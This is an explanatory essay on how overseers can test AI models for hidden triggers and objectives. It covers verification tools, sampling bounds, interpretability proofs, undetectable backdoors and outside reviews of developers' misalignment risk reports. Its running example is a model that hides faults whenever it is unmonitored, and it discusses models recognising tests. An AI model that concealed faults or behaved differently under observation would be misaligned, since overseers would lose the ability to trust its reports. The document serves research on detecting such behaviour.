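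Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all of them. Their tool verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Later tools compute tighter bounds on neuron values and split cases only when necessary. By 2022, VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but Llama 4 Maverick has almost 3,000 times as many.

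Logic-based explanations use the same tools to find which features guarantee a prediction. The program starts with every feature fixed at its present value and frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if freeing it means the prediction is no longer guaranteed. For an unreported fault in R = F × M, the program can free F, because there is never a report without monitoring. It can't also free M, because the model would report a monitored fault. The explanation is therefore "M = 0", the trigger that complete methods miss when the baseline is (0, 0).

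The explanation can depend on the order in which the program tries to release features. If there is no fault and no monitoring, either F = 0 or M = 0 alone guarantees silence, and the program keeps whichever feature it tries to release second. An overseer who sees only the explanation "F = 0" would not learn about the trigger.

For text, an overseer can sometimes replace the proof with exhaustive testing. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the overseer can run the model 50,000 times to check whether any replacement for one particular token in a prompt changes the answer. This works for a model of any size and doesn't require the weights. But replacing two tokens at once gives 2.5 billion combinations, and three gives 125 trillion. A region an overseer can check completely is therefore likely to contain only small variations on prompts the overseer has already chosen.

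### Showing that a feature rarely changes the output

An overseer can cover a much wider range of inputs by accepting a statistical guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it, except in special cases where attributions are reliable, such as linear models. To find out whether monitoring affects reports, an overseer could proceed as follows:

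1. Choose a distribution of cases, such as all the machine inspections in the past year.
2. Draw n cases from it independently.
3. Run the model on each case with M = 1 and with M = 0, changing nothing else.
4. Count the cases in which the output changes.

Let p be the true proportion of cases in which the output would change. The probability of seeing no change in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the overseer sees none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is only 5%:

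(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the bound 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. If the output changes in none of 3,000 cases, the overseer can state with 95% confidence that monitoring changes the output in at most 0.1% of cases from this distribution. If it changes in one case, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

This guarantee holds for any model, however complicated or dishonest, as long as it responds to the sampled cases as it would to others from the same distribution. The impossibility theorem showed that complete and linear attributions at a single input cannot give a comparable guarantee about local behaviour.

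The choice of distribution can decide the result. Suppose only one inspection in 10,000 involves a fault. The dishonest model reacts to monitoring only when there is a fault, so its true rate of change is 0.01%. A random sample of 3,000 inspections has about a 74% chance of including no faults, in which case the model would pass. The certificate would be correct, since 0.01% is below the 0.1% limit, but it would be useless to someone who cares about faults. If the overseer sampled only inspections with faults, the model would fail on the first case.

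Even with a sensible distribution, the sampled cases are unlikely to include rare triggers. If a trigger occurs once in a billion inputs, the chance that 3,000 cases include it is about three in a million. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the overseer would need three billion cases without a single change.

Testing many features also takes more cases. If the overseer tests 100 features and wants 95% confidence in all the results together, each test can have an error rate of at most 0.05%. The bound for each feature is then 7.6/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires 7,600 cases per feature. With a language model, the overseer should compare scores or fix the random choices, because two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance.

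If the overseer uses attributions to decide which prompts to test first, a change in the output still settles the question. But if there is no change, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the overseer didn't choose the prompts at random.

Monitoring is also harder to switch on and off for a real language model. The overseer can replace "Engineers will review this log" with "Nobody will review this log", but the rest of the prompt may still look like a test. If the model treats both versions as tests, it may behave the same way in both, and the result won't apply to real use. Cases taken from real use reduce this problem, although the model might still notice something odd about the replacement sentence.

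#### Guarantees from training and from understanding

The way Merlin-Arthur classifiers are trained provides a guarantee about a distribution of inputs. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) train a classifier called Arthur that sees only a few features of each input. A program called Merlin selects features that help Arthur find the right class, and another called Morgana selects features that might lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur may also decline to answer. If Arthur usually succeeds with Merlin's features and is rarely misled by Morgana's, Merlin's features must carry information about the class, and the two measured success rates give a lower limit on how much information they carry.

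Without Morgana, Merlin could use a code. For example, he could show a patch of sky for every bird and a patch of grass for every dog, even when both pictures contain sky and grass. Arthur would then give the right answers from patches that reveal nothing about the animal. Morgana could defeat this code by showing the grass in a picture of a bird. The guarantee therefore assumes that Morgana is not much worse at searching than Merlin, and it depends on how the features are correlated. It has been tested on two small datasets. Because the guarantee concerns averages, it would not exclude a rare trigger.

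A compact proof uses an explanation of how a network works to prove how well the network performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) studies small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list proves its accuracy, but the number of lists grows quickly, reaching about 17 million for four numbers from 0 to 63. An accurate explanation of the model's mechanism allows a shorter proof because it shows that many lists don't need to be checked separately.

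Gross and colleagues used explanations of how 151 trained models work to prove bounds on the models' accuracy. More faithful explanations led to tighter bounds, so the tightness of a bound can measure an explanation's quality regardless of whether people find it convincing. An exact attribution sum provides no such measure. Small errors with no apparent structure, which the explanations did not cover, added up and weakened the bounds. A similar problem would probably be much worse in a large language model, where even the successful attribution graphs left a good deal to error nodes. And a proof that a model is right on 99.9% of inputs would not rule out a trigger that controls its behavior on the remaining 0.1%.

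### Why no test rules out every trigger

An overseer who wants to certify that a model has no trigger first has to specify which behaviour would count as triggered. All language models respond to cues, and some of these responses are harmless, such as answering a French request in French. A reasonable certificate would state that no input leads to a particular kind of harmful output, such as a misleading report, but nobody has a formal definition that separates misleading reports from honest ones in ordinary text.

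Even with such a definition, the overseer could not test every input. At a trillion runs per second, checking the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts would take more than 10²⁷ years, and real prompts are much longer.

Cleverer tests might find triggers without trying every input, but a dishonest developer may be able to hide a trigger from them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a trigger that no efficient test of its outputs can detect and, for some simple kinds of network, one that efficient inspection of the weights can't detect either. Their proofs assume that secure digital signatures exist and that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

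This result concerns cryptographic triggers, which nothing in ordinary training favors. The methods described earlier have found many simpler triggers, and the part of the result about weights doesn't cover today's language models. But an overseer who distrusts the developer can't treat passed tests as proof that a model has no trigger, however many tests there were. Supervising the training, or repeating it independently, would provide evidence that tests of the finished model can't.

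An overseer could issue a narrower certificate about triggers by showing that no single token added to the end of any of 1,000 chosen prompts makes the model hide a fault. This would take 50 million short runs, which may be feasible for a small model. The certificate would not cover longer triggers, triggers in other positions, or other prompts.

### How outside evaluators judge the evidence on misalignment

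Even a proof that a model has no trigger would not rule out an objective that calls for the same action in every situation, such as concealing every fault. A clean audit provides limited evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one. Suppose also that the audit would find such an objective 60% of the time, which is close to the best success rate on AuditBench, and would never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.04/0.94, or about 4%. The actual reduction could be smaller, because a natural objective may be harder to find than a planted behaviour.

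Developers therefore make arguments about risk rather than claim to have proved that hidden objectives are absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and argues that unknown, severe misalignment of the pervasive kind is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how the models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they don't share weaknesses.

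For context-dependent misalignment, including behaviour behind a trigger, Anthropic argues only that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is absent. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophic harm being low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident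 that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledge that the review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the process.

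METR had reached a similar view in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because it thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the assessment.

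The October review's low risk estimate depends mostly on what the models can't do. The estimate could therefore be low even if a model had a hidden objective, as long as the model couldn't yet do much about it. Evaluators would have to reconsider the estimate for each more capable model.
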